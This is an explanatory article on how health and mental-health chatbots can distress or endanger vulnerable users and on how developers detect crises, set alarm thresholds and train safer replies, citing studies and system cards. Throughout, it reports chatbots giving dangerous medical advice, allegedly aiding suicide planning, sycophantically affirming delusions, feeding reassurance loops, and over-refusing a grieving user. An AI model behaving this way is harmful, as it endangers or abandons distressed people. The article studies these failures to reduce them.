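# Keeping health and mental-health chatbots from distressing vulnerable users

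## The users, the chatbots and the kinds of harm

Health and mental-health chatbots converse with people about illness, treatment or emotional trouble. Some run inside apps that a clinic or company designed for the purpose, but many people use ChatGPT or another general assistant. Some users are ill, very young, frightened or thinking about suicide, and a reply that would not bother someone else can upset them badly or put them in danger. Developers try to prevent such replies, notice when a user is in trouble and direct that user to a human, but some of these measures also upset users.

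Nearly all current chatbots run on a large language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next word. The developer then trains the model on sample conversations and people's ratings of its replies until it answers like an assistant. The model generates each reply during the conversation, and the same message can get different replies, so no clinician can review everything a chatbot might tell a patient before the chatbot goes on sale.

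A company that builds a product on such a model usually adds a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation starts and the user normally never sees. A hospital's system prompt might tell the chatbot to answer only questions about knee surgery and to send anything about medication to a nurse. These instructions influence what the model says, but it may not always follow them. A guardrail is any part of a system that checks, blocks, changes or steers what a chatbot says. The system prompt can serve as a guardrail, and so can a classifier, a model that sorts each message or reply into categories such as "safe" or "self-harm risk" so that the product can respond differently to worrying ones.

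### Three settings

Most of the public alarm concerns general chatbots that people use for emotional support, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) notes that their makers do not market them as health care and regulators do not treat them that way. No one assesses users at the start, and a conversation that begins with a job application can turn to the user's despair forty messages later.

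A dedicated mental-health app, such as Woebot, Wysa or Therabot, has a narrower purpose. Its developer knows that people open it because of their mood or worries, and can start with screening questions or limit the conversation to exercises from an established therapy.

Chatbots also inform patients about a physical illness or a procedure. A hospital may offer one before an operation, or a patient may paste a scan report into a general chatbot at home. Salud America!'s *Chatbot Diagnosis*, which draws on a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026, reports that one in four Americans use chatbots to diagnose symptoms, partly because they are fast and inexpensive. Someone who asks about a lab result wants information rather than comfort and may not connect the exchange with mental health, but the answer can frighten them just as much.

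A good trial of a supervised mental-health app is weak evidence that a general chatbot such as ChatGPT is safe for someone using it alone. Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026) reviewed 119 articles in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*. They found that earlier reviews of the benefits typically cover chatbots that researchers deployed as mental-health tools, often under a study protocol and with clinicians watching, but that much of the reported harm, including the most severe, comes from people using general chatbots alone.

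### From ELIZA to the courts

In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that picked a keyword out of the user's sentence and turned it into a question. If a user mentioned their mother, it asked to hear more about her. Users found it comforting, which surprised Weizenbaum. For decades most of its successors also kept to scripts, which made them stiff but predictable. Tessa, a chatbot that the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, offered to people worried about their eating, also began with scripted replies. The company that ran it later added generative features, and in May 2023 the charity took it offline after users reported that it had given them dieting advice. By then ChatGPT had been public for half a year. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Google and Character.AI, a company whose users chat with invented characters, over the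 suicide of her 14-year-old son. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, as JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported, so the case produced no ruling on whether the chatbot had contributed to the death. The parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in August 2025. Florida sued the company in June 2026, and eight more states did so on October 14. The states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). Character.AI declared bankruptcy that week, as Harrison Dupré's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026) reported. By early November Google faced a suit alleging that its Gemini chatbot had helped a 13-year-old girl plan her suicide, which Common Dreams'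 *'Should Terrify All of Us'* (2026) describes.

### Who is vulnerable, and how many

Lawsuits and news stories cannot show how common such cases are, because journalists write about the worst outcomes and nobody counts the similar conversations that ended well. Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026) collected 71 news articles about 36 alleged cases for *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*. Most of the articles with full data on outcomes concerned a suicide. The usual evidence was a chat log or a screenshot, and only one of 61 reports rested on police or medical records. The researchers say these reports do not support any conclusion about cause.

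A vulnerable user is someone whose illness, age, situation or current state makes a bad reply more likely to harm them. Someone can be vulnerable because they have a diagnosis, are thirteen, are waiting for a biopsy result or haven't slept for three nights. The last two are temporary, so a fixed list of vulnerable groups will always miss people.

The largest count comes from OpenAI. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) announced that the company had retrained ChatGPT to handle distress better, and estimated the share of users who show each of three kinds of warning sign in a given week. The last column applies those shares to 900 million users, the figure NPR used in its own calculation.

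| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week, if 900 million use ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 630,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) | 1,350,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1,350,000 |

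One person can show several signs, so adding these rows together would count some people more than once. OpenAI's own systems did the sorting, and the company warns that small changes in method can shift such low figures considerably. The estimates date from October 2025 and cover only what people typed, so they miss anyone who is planning suicide but writes about something else. Even so, with this many users, roughly one in 700 is as many people each week as live in a large city.

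Surveys give much higher figures because they count any use for mental health, not only use in a crisis. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports that nearly a third of adults who use generative AI have turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or similar help, as have almost half of those users with severe psychological distress. In *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support*, Sandle (2026) reports a share of nearly 3% among adolescents surveyed in England, though it was markedly higher among marginalised and vulnerable young people. NPR cites a study that found a share of as many as one in five among American teenagers and young adults. Differences in age and in the questions asked probably explain part of that gap, and it would be unwise to quote either figure as the rate for "young people".

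In *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, Diel, Weber and colleagues (2026) surveyed adults on their first visit to a psychotherapy outpatient clinic at the university hospital in Essen, Germany, between October 2025 and March 2026. All of them had at least one diagnosed mental disorder. Of the 812 who answered, 245 (30.1%) had consulted a chatbot about their mental health. These users were on average nine years younger than the other respondents, and more of them were women. Patients already in therapy used chatbots about as often as those who had never had therapy. Having an anxiety disorder was associated with higher use, even after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and education.

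Of these users, 62% chose ChatGPT, and hardly any named an app designed for mental health. This result is harder to interpret because the questionnaire gave ChatGPT as its example and many therapy apps are not available in Germany. Still, an engineer who wants to protect patients like these has to start with general-purpose products, because those are the ones the patients use.

Of the 197 users who answered a question about crises, 121 had turned to a chatbot during one, and 82 of those 121 (68%) had found it unhelpful. The patients decided for themselves what counted as a crisis, the researchers saw none of the conversations, and the chatbots included models from several years. The question also didn't cover what had gone wrong, so "unhelpful" could mean a dangerous answer, a curt refusal or a list of breathing exercises that did nothing. Some patients may simply have found the replies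 hard to understand. Those with an unhelpful crisis experience rated the chatbot's replies 54 out of 100 for being understandable, compared with 71 among those who had never used one in a crisis. Diel and colleagues suggest that people in acute distress may struggle to take in what they read, or that a bad experience may lower the later rating.

### Distress, crisis and two ways to measure anxiety

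Distress is strong unpleasant emotion, with or without danger to anyone. A crisis is a situation with signs of imminent danger to the user or someone else. A man who rages at a chatbot about his divorce may be very distressed but safe, while someone who has decided on suicide may write calmly, even cheerfully. Distress calls for de-escalation, which means responding in a way that helps intense emotion subside. A crisis calls for both de-escalation and referral, which means directing the user to a crisis line, a clinician, a relative or another person who can act.

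We similarly need to distinguish how anxious a person feels now from how anxious they have felt for weeks. Researchers often measure state anxiety, which is anxiety in the moment, with the state part of the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory (STAI). It has 20 statements about feeling calm, tense, worried and so on. The person rates each from 1 to 4 for how well it fits right now, giving a total between 20 and 80. The trait part covers how the person generally feels. On the GAD-7, named after generalised anxiety disorder, people rate how often seven problems, such as being unable to stop worrying, have bothered them over the past two weeks. Each answer scores 0 to 3, for a total of 0 to 21, and clinicians commonly treat 10 or more as a reason to look further.

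A ten-minute chat can lower a STAI state score, which measures anxiety in the moment. It can hardly change a GAD-7 score if the user answers accurately, because the GAD-7 covers the past two weeks and nearly all of that time came before the chat. A study that reports only the STAI state score shows that people felt calmer when they closed the app, but not how they felt over the following month. The two scores can move in opposite directions when comfort relieves anxiety briefly but keeps it going over time.

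### Four kinds of harm

In their review, Diel and colleagues counted 22 types of risk in the conceptual literature, from invented medical facts to leaked data and sudden server shutdowns. Four kinds of harm arise within the conversation, where the outcome depends on the chatbot's wording. The short exchanges below are invented.

A chatbot's reply can harm users by frightening them or by giving dangerous advice. Suppose a woman asks, the night before a knee operation, whether people ever wake up under anaesthetic. The chatbot says they do and describes patients who lay paralysed and aware, but leaves out how rare this is. Although every sentence is true, the reply frightens her and she does not sleep. Dangerous advice, by contrast, may not upset the user. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had drawn up a schedule for tapering off the medication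 that was keeping her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). Such advice can read as calm and competent, so a system that checks only for upset users would let it through.

A chatbot can miss signs of a crisis. For example, a man might mention that he has found a new home for his dog and written to both his sisters, then ask how to cancel his phone contract. These may be signs that he is planning suicide, but the chatbot congratulates him on being organised and explains how to cancel. According to the review by Diel and colleagues, chatbots typically give adequate safety information when researchers send them invented messages that mention suicide outright, but they sometimes rate a case as more or less severe than professionals do. Such tests can reveal a chatbot's mistakes, but they don't measure how often those mistakes happen with real users or what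 follows when they do.

**Comfort that strengthens a symptom.** Reassurance seeking means asking repeatedly for comfort or certainty, which relieves anxiety briefly but can keep it going. For example, a man who fears cancer describes a lump in his neck, and the chatbot tells him it is most likely a swollen gland. He feels better for twenty minutes, then asks about its size and whether it should move. By midnight he has asked eleven times. Each answer may be correct, but the chatbot keeps answering after a friend would have lost patience. Patients in the Essen clinic reported similar behaviour, including questions about lymph nodes and cancer. Others with eating disorders had used chatbots to count calories or plan weight loss. Chatbots also tend towards sycophancy, meaning they agree with whatever the user believes, which can do similar damage when the user holds a delusion.

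**Safeguards can themselves cause distress.** A woman tells a chatbot that her brother died by suicide last spring and that she still sets a place for him at dinner. The word "suicide" triggers a classifier, and the chatbot replies that it cannot discuss the topic and gives her the number of a crisis line. She is distressed but not in danger, and she had finally told someone. A refusal is a reply that declines to engage with what the user asked or disclosed. It is an over-refusal when an ordinary reply would have been safe, as it would have been here. A developer could avoid this by making the classifier less sensitive, at the risk of missing more crises. Even the more sensitive version would have missed the man with the dog, because he never used the word.

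## Detecting distress and danger in what users write

A detector can classify both the bereaved woman and the man with the dog correctly only if it accounts for what users mean as well as the words they use. Many developers now use a small language model for this.

Such a detector handles one user message, or turn, at a time. The product adds the message to the conversation so far, along with a description of the categories to choose from. The model processes all of this as one text and computes the probability of each possible next word. Because it has been trained to answer in a fixed form, the next word is nearly always "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability of "unsafe" serves as a score. If the score exceeds a threshold chosen by the developer, the product raises an alarm. The detector also returns a category, such as self-harm, so that the product can respond accordingly.

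The earlier conversation matters because the same words can mean different things. "It will all be over on Friday" is harmless from a student who has been complaining about exams, but alarming from someone who wrote ten minutes ago that their family would be better off without them.

### Word lists and general filters

A keyword list is the simplest detector. It costs little to run, works instantly, and makes it easy to see why a message was flagged. But people who write about suicide often avoid the word and use slang such as "unalive". Developers can add slang to the list, but they cannot anticipate a code that one user has invented. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental-health app whose maker employs most of the research team. One user had invented a code that used shapes for self-harm and suicidal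 thoughts, and colours for how close they were to acting. When this user later wrote only in code, even the app's trained classifier did not flag the messages, although the chatbot responded with crisis resources.

General moderation filters are classifiers that technology companies built to keep hateful, violent or sexual material off their services. Most also have a category for self-harm. They handle paraphrase better than word lists do, but they mainly detect whether a topic is present. A patient who describes a suicide attempt from ten years ago is writing about self-harm but may not be in danger.

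In *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (May 2026), Kim, Wang and colleagues ran three moderation filters on 258 transcripts of counselling between humans. OpenAI's filter caught 9% of the harmful content, Google's ShieldGemma 3% and Meta's Llama Guard 3 34%. The scores concern harmful replies by the counsellor, such as dismissive or aggressive ones, so they bear on checks of a chatbot's own replies. The study did not measure how often the filters miss users in crisis. Llama Guard's higher score is also weak evidence that it detects harmful replies better, because about 90% of its flags came from a rule that treats specialised medical, legal or financial advice as unsafe, and counsellors often give advice. When Kim and colleagues averaged each filter's accuracy on harmful and harmless content, all three scored between 51% and 53%, where chance would give 50%. The labels are somewhat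 uncertain, because two annotators compared their judgments on only 25 transcripts and then divided up the rest.

### Detectors built for mental-health talk

In *MindGuard*, Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues (2026) describe two classifiers that the company Sword Health built to distinguish painful conversation from danger. The classifiers sort user messages into three categories. "Safe" includes depression without suicidal thoughts, past trauma and figures of speech such as "I'm drowning in work". "Self-harm" covers open and indirect signs that the user may hurt themselves. "Harm to others" covers threats against identifiable people and the abuse or neglect of dependents. The team separated the two kinds of danger because clinicians have different duties in each. Clinicians work with a suicidal patient on a safety plan, but a credible threat against someone else may oblige them to protect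 that person or report the case.

To test the classifiers, ten licensed psychologists played patients in 25-minute chats with a therapy chatbot. Three other psychologists then labelled each user message in 67 of the conversations. They could see everything earlier in the conversation, but not the chatbot's reply to the message. A majority of the three judged only 42 of the 1,134 messages (3.7%) unsafe, 20 for self-harm and 22 for harm to others.

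All three psychologists agreed on 94.4% of the turns, but nearly every turn was safe, so even people who labeled carelessly would agree most of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.57, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The psychologists therefore disagreed fairly often about the few turns that mattered most, and the classifier can only match their majority.

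Real crises are rare, so the team trained MindGuard on invented ones. They wrote about 300 scenarios with clinicians' help and had one language model play the patient while another played the therapist. The patient model then labelled every user message five times, and the team kept the most frequent label. The model had the whole conversation to work from, including the ending, which a detector in use never has. This produced 5,812 labelled messages, about 38% of them unsafe.

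The table compares MindGuard with two general models given the same kind of category descriptions. Sensitivity is the share of unsafe turns that a detector flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of safe turns that it flags. The second column shows the false alarm rate when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of unsafe turns. The other columns show errors at each model's default setting. "4B" means 4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

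| Detector | False alarm rate at 95% sensitivity | Self-harm turns missed (of 20) | Harm-to-others turns missed (of 22) | Safe turns wrongly flagged (of 1,092) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindGuard 8B | 5.4% | 5 | 0 | 32 |
| MindGuard 4B | 5.5% | 6 | 0 | 40 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 8.8% | 13 | 8 | 11 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 13.3% | 5 | 7 | 17 |

At the default setting, the larger MindGuard missed the same number of self-harm turns as gpt-oss-safeguard, a general model from OpenAI that is fifteen times its size. MindGuard did better only on threats and abuse, and it raised nearly twice as many false alarms. The numbers are very imprecise because there were so few unsafe turns. Missing 5 out of 20 is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 9% to 49%.

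The table also shows that higher sensitivity brings more false alarms. At its default setting, the larger MindGuard caught 37 of the 42 unsafe turns and raised 32 false alarms. Reaching 95% sensitivity means catching 40, with about 59 false alarms, or about nine more for each additional catch. The researchers could find the threshold for 95% sensitivity because they had the labels, but a developer has to choose a threshold before knowing what users will write.

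Farinhas and colleagues also tested whether the alarms changed how a chatbot responded. In 725 simulated conversations, a language model playing a patient began with everyday stress and then introduced a crisis. A chatbot running on the model GLM-4.6 continued without any safety response in 25.1% of them, and adding the smaller MindGuard cut this to 7.6%. But GLM-4.6 also labelled the training data and graded these conversations, so the test could easily miss any kind of danger that GLM-4.6 overlooks.

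Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, evaluated a filter from the health-technology company Verily. The filter is a language model with detailed instructions to first decide whether a message shows a crisis and then name the type, such as suicide, psychosis, eating-disorder behaviour, neglect or substance misuse.

The team's own test set contained 1,800 messages written by language models, half of them describing crises. The filter missed 9 of the 900 crisis messages (99.0% sensitivity) and wrongly flagged 7 of the 900 others (a 0.8% false alarm rate). The second set contained 794 messages by human writers, which the team took from a public NVIDIA collection and relabelled. On this set, the filter caught 98.2% of crisis messages, but its false alarm rate rose to 14.1%.

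The first set was easier because about 91% of its crisis messages stated the danger outright, and its harmless messages were about appointments, insurance, test results and similar matters. A filter can easily tell a billing question from a suicidal message, but it is much less reliable when someone is grieving, joking or describing the past, as users of a mental-health chatbot constantly do. For such a product, 14% is probably the better guide, although neither set contains the kind of long conversations these users have.

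The choice of test messages also changes how general filters compare. OpenAI's moderation filter caught 42% of the crises in Verily's set but 88% in NVIDIA's. Verily's set includes types of crisis that OpenAI's filter has no category for, whereas NVIDIA's messages all concerned suicide and self-harm.

### Grading emotion

MindGuard and the Verily filter are designed to detect danger, so neither should flag a patient who is terrified but in no danger. To detect this kind of distress, developers often use a model that the psychologist James Russell published in 1980. It places every emotion on two scales, valence (how pleasant or unpleasant the emotion is) and arousal (how calm or agitated the person is). *Copewell* (2026), a design for a wellness app, divides the resulting map into four quadrants and assigns a different AI agent to each.

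Valence alone is not enough to tell some kinds of distress apart. *Cognitive World Model for Progressive BDI/E Trajectory Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (2026) gives sadness and anxiety the same valence, −2.0, so a user who cannot get out of bed gets the same valence score as one who is panicking. The two differ in arousal. *ER-EDF* (2026), a framework for spoken conversation, uses both valence and arousal to choose a response. For unpleasant emotions, it prescribes de-escalation when arousal is high and only validation (acknowledging that the feeling makes sense) when arousal is low.

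A program can estimate valence and arousal without a trained classifier. *Where do LLMs Fall Short in CBT-Guided Affective Reasoning?* (2026) uses a list of more than 20,000 English words that people have rated on both scales, and tracks the ratings from turn to turn. Like other word lists, it can misread negation, since "I'm not afraid any more" still contains "afraid".

Trained models can account for negation, but what they learn depends on who rated the training texts. The raters are usually people other than the writer, so a model learns to estimate how upset the writer seems, which may differ from how upset the writer is. *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (2026) describes an entry in a research competition that instead used writers' ratings of themselves. American service workers wrote short essays over several years and rated their own valence (how pleasant or unpleasant they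 felt) and arousal (how calm or activated they felt).

Neither scale measures danger, and a detector that looked only for high arousal would miss a calm message from someone who has decided on suicide. Danger needs its own scale, which can have more than two levels. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) grades each turn of its simulated conversations on five levels: no risk, early signs, suicidal thoughts, planning and action. A product using this scale could ask a gentle question at early signs and keep its emergency response for planning and action.

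### Why most alarms are false

A detector with 95% sensitivity and a 5% false alarm rate, roughly MindGuard's figures, sounds reliable. Whether its alarms are usually right depends on something else, the prevalence, which is the share of turns that really are unsafe. If *s* is the sensitivity, *f* the false alarm rate and *p* the prevalence, then

share of alarms that are right = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

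The table works this out for 10,000 turns.

| Prevalence | Unsafe turns | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7% (MindGuard's test set) | 370 | 352 | 482 | 42% |
| 0.15% (assumed) | 15 | 14 | 499 | 3% |
| 0.05% (assumed) | 5 | 5 | 500 | 1% |

The detector is equally accurate in every row, and only the prevalence changes. Prevalence is high in the first row because the psychologists who played the patients had instructions to act out high-risk cases as well as ordinary ones. The other two rows match OpenAI's estimates for suicide risk, 0.15% of weekly users and 0.05% of messages. The message figure is the closer guide for a detector that judges single messages. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. At 0.15% prevalence, a detector with 95% sensitivity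 would need a false alarm rate of about 0.14% for half of its alarms to be right. The rates for MindGuard and the Verily filter were far higher.

Nelson and colleagues did a similar calculation for an assumed prevalence of 2%. With the error rates from their own messages, 72% of the Verily filter's alarms would be correct, but the formula gives about 12% with the error rates from the NVIDIA messages. A test set in which half the messages are crises can show whether one detector beats another, but not what share of alarms would be false when crises are rare. *Text Psychometrics*, which used conversations from an American crisis text service, therefore compared its methods on balanced sets and ran a separate test with realistic proportions.

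False alarms also add up over a conversation. MindGuard's test conversations had 17 user turns on average. If each safe turn had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, 58% of entirely safe 17-turn conversations would set off at least one (1 − 0.95^17).

In practice the errors are not independent. They may cluster among certain users, such as people who like dark jokes. Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, tested a successor to MindGuard on simulated conversations. The successor wrongly flagged about 4% of safe turns but only 15% of safe conversations. If the errors were independent, it would have wrongly flagged 15% of conversations within four turns, and most conversations were longer than that. The 58% figure is therefore probably too high, but wrongly flagging 15% would still affect many people.

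### Matching the threshold to the response

Whether it is acceptable for only 3% of alarms to be right depends on what an alarm does. Suppose missing a real crisis does *m* units of harm and a false alarm does *c*. An alarm is then worth raising whenever the probability of a crisis exceeds *c* / (*c* + *m*). If the alarm only displays a helpline number, a developer might judge a miss 500 times as bad as a needless display, and should then accept alarms that are right once in 501 times. If the alarm contacts a teenager's parents, a false one can do real damage at home. If a miss is only ten times as bad as that, the probability of a crisis should be at least 9% before the alarm is raised. These ratios are invented. Any threshold a developer picks implies a ratio, even though real ratios are hard to establish, partly because they depend on how users feel when a system wrongly flags them.

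Companies' products roughly follow the principle that an alarm with more serious consequences should require stronger evidence. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, runs a classifier that triggers a banner with ways to reach human support. The classifier also deliberately flags fiction about suicide, which would be hard to defend if the alarm ended the conversation. By contrast, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says the company may notify a teenager's parents only after both its system and trained human reviewers have found possible signs of acute distress.

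An alarm can also move a message to the front of a queue for staff. Stanford HAI's *Using NLP to Detect Mental Health Crises* (2024) reports on a detector that cut the time to reach a patient in crisis from 10 hours to 10 minutes. A false alarm takes about a minute of a clinician's time, and the patient doesn't have to be told. But if there are too many false alarms, staff stop taking the alarms seriously.

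A low threshold is also more practical if the first alarm only triggers a second check. In the system that Areias and colleagues tested, a fast classifier flags messages even on weak signs of risk. A slower model then reasons about each flagged message and discards exaggerations, metaphors and accounts of the past that carry no current risk. If a second check like this let through one false alarm in ten, the 499 false alarms in the 0.15% row would fall to about 50. But it will also sometimes discard a real crisis.

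Ash has a two-stage detector of this kind, and its audit gives some idea of what such a system misses with real users. An LLM judge, a language model that assesses conversations against written criteria, flagged 800 of the 20,000 conversations for possible suicidal thoughts or self-injury. Ash's detector had already caught 456 of these. Clinicians reviewed the other 344 and confirmed a risk in 80. The detector therefore caught at most 85% of the real cases among the flagged conversations, assuming all 456 were real. In 77 of the 80 missed conversations, the chatbot had offered crisis resources even though the detector raised no alarm, which is a good argument for not relying on the detector alone. Stamatis and colleagues note that clinicians saw only conversations the judge had flagged, so the real number of misses may be higher.

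### Danger that builds up over time

The remarks of the man with the dog are worrying only in combination, so no single turn should obviously trigger an alarm. Experts also disagree about where danger begins. In the study by Areias and colleagues, psychologists marked this point in simulated conversations. When at least two of them judged a conversation unsafe, they chose the same turn in only 61% of cases.

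The detector's results depend heavily on what one counts. It flagged 92% of the unsafe conversations at some point, but only 57% of the unsafe turns. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, since a turn counted as unsafe if even one psychologist thought so. But the detector was also late, and in 21% of the unsafe conversations its first alarm came two or more turns after the psychologists' first mark. That delay may not matter if someone is slowly describing a bad month, but it could matter a great deal if they are about to log off.

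The signs can also be spread over several conversations. A user might write about feeling hopeless on Monday, then ask an ordinary-looking question in a new chat on Thursday. A detector that sees only the current conversation would miss Monday's message. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes how the company tried to address both problems. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to interpret requests in light of earlier warning signs and introduced safety summaries, which are short factual notes that a separate model writes about earlier signs of serious danger. The company keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only when a serious safety concern arises.

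In OpenAI's own tests, which imitated high-risk situations, safe responses to suicide and self-harm cases rose by 50% within long conversations and by 39% across several conversations. The company did not publish the starting points, so a 50% rise could mean going from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. It also rated the notes, which scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. A false note could make ChatGPT needlessly cautious with someone in later conversations, while a detector's false alarm affects only one reply. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the notes, which is reassuring for most people but doesn't show what happens to the few whose notes are wrong.

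### Voice and body sensors

People increasingly talk to chatbots aloud, and a voice can reveal distress that the words do not. Many voice assistants lose this information because they convert speech to text and pass on only the transcript. Newer models process the sound directly, which ought to help.

Hearing a user's voice has so far not helped models much in detecting mild emotion. *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (Luo, Lu and Salam, 2026) used a speech program to read 353 questions aloud with neutral or frustrated wording, each in both a neutral and a frustrated voice, and asked eight voice models to judge the tone. When only the voice was frustrated, no model labelled more than 3.1% of the recordings as frustrated. However, seven of the eight detected strong acted anger in at least 73% of recordings.

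Human listeners heard frustration in 56% of the frustrated recordings but also in 25% of the neutral ones, so even people were unreliable at this task. Measurements of the sound suggest the task is hard because the frustrated voice had only slightly higher arousal than the neutral one and almost the same valence. The study used synthetic speech and ordinary questions, and frustration is very different from despair. Still, a developer should not assume that a chatbot that accepts speech will detect when a user sounds upset.

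Watches and rings measure heart rate, sleep and breathing, and some health chatbots now use these data. A fast heartbeat is a sign of arousal but gives little indication of whether the person feels good or bad, so exercise, coffee, excitement and fear can all look alike. Lee and Calvo (2026), in *Front-End Ethics for Sensor-Fused Health Conversational Agents*, warn that people still treat sensor readings as objective. If a watch displays "you are stressed" when a woman has only climbed the stairs, she may believe it and start to worry. Her heart then beats faster, and the next reading seems to confirm the first. The danger is greatest when she hasn't asked for the alert, perhaps during a meeting, because people who ask about their data are usually readier to interpret it.

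Lee and Calvo suggest that the chatbot describe the signal from the user's watch neutrally, ask about the cause, for instance whether the user has just exercised, and accept corrections from the user. When the system detects possible anxiety, they suggest that it show less detail and express less certainty. An anxious person can still tell from a question about exercise that the watch has detected something. Lee and Calvo argue for this design but don't test it in an experiment, so their paper can't show how often an alert makes people anxious or whether the gentler wording prevents it.

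## Preventing harmful replies

Flagging a message with a detector helps the user only if the reply improves. Suppose a man writes to a chatbot at one in the morning: "She left three weeks ago and I can't take it anymore. Nothing helps." He may be heartbroken and short of sleep, or he may be thinking about suicide. The reply could overlook the possibility of suicide, agree with him that nothing will help, or treat him as an emergency when he wanted to talk about his marriage.

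Developers can try to prevent harmful replies at several stages. They train the model before anyone uses it and put instructions in the system prompt. They can also design the product to select which model answers a user, supply text that clinicians have approved, and check each reply before displaying it.

### Training

Developers must decide what a good reply is before they can train a model to handle distress. For its October 2025 update of ChatGPT, OpenAI wrote guides that describe the features of sensitive conversations and how the model should and shouldn't behave in them. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped by writing ideal replies, rating the replies of different models or advising on the approach. The company wanted ChatGPT to detect indirect signs of suicide risk, support users' relationships with other people, and avoid affirming unfounded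 beliefs that may be linked to distress.

OpenAI estimates that the update cut undesired replies in real use by 65% to 80%. The table shows that estimate alongside results from two tests on deliberately difficult conversations. In the first, other language models graded the replies of the August and October versions of GPT-5. In the second, clinicians compared the October version with GPT-4o, an older model.

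| Conversations about | Estimated fall in undesired replies in real use | Desired replies, August → October (graded by models) | Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o (judged by clinicians) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania or delusions | 65% | 27% → 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 77% → 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 80% | 50% → 97% | 42% |

These figures don't show how often ChatGPT still gives a bad reply in ordinary use. OpenAI reported a 65% fall but not the rate before the update, so nobody outside the company can calculate the current rate.

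The scores graded by models probably exaggerate the gain. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built these tests around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal replies. A new model will usually do better on cases chosen for an older model's mistakes, even if it is no better overall. OpenAI also used the guides both to train the model and to track its performance, so a high score shows that the replies follow the guides but not whether the guides are right.

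In the tests graded by models, the October version of GPT-5 gave fewer undesired replies than the August version, by 89% for psychosis and mania, 61% for suicide and self-harm, and 94% for emotional reliance. Clinicians who compared the October version with GPT-4o found only 39% to 52% fewer. The improvement over GPT-4o should have been the larger one, because OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) had estimated that GPT-5 already gave at least 25% fewer poor replies than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. Differences between the test conversations may explain some of this discrepancy, but the clinicians' figures seem the safer guide.

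Even the clinicians agreed on whether a reply was good in only 71% to 77% of cases. If half the replies were undesirable, two people guessing at random would agree 50% of the time, so the clinicians' agreement was roughly halfway between chance and full agreement.

Training doesn't slow the reply, and it can handle wordings that no keyword list contains. It is weaker in long conversations. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly point to a helpline when someone first mentions suicide, then many messages later give an answer that breaks its own rules. OpenAI reported that the October version was over 95% reliable on a new set of difficult long conversations. That is high for a test of hard cases, but users who keep typing for hours are still relying on training where it is least dependable.

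Training can also cause over-refusal, where a model learns to avoid any painful subject. OpenAI tries to limit this with a method called safe completions, which trains the model to give as much help as it safely can, even if that means a partial answer, instead of refusing.

Newer models don't always keep the gains of older ones. OpenAI published test results for GPT-5.1 in a report called a system card. The fast version scored 88.3% on conversations about psychosis, mania or delusions, compared with 94.4% for the October version of GPT-5.

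By September 2026, results still varied between companies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra matched or outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on every safety test. It handled harmful requests more safely and refused fewer harmless ones, so developers can sometimes improve both. Astra also improved on conversations about self-harm in which no single message reveals the danger, like the one with the man who had found a new home for his dog. For users under 18, OpenAI trained Astra to follow stricter rules on eating disorders, self-harm and emotional reliance.

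Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model. Mythos 5.1 rarely over-refused when users raised sensitive topics, but it gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. These requests cover many kinds of misuse, so the result is limited evidence of how the model responds to distressed users in particular. The cards also can't be used to rank Anthropic and OpenAI, because each company tests its own models on its own conversations. OpenAI warns that even its own scores are generally not comparable from one card to the next, since the tests and the grading change.

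### The system prompt

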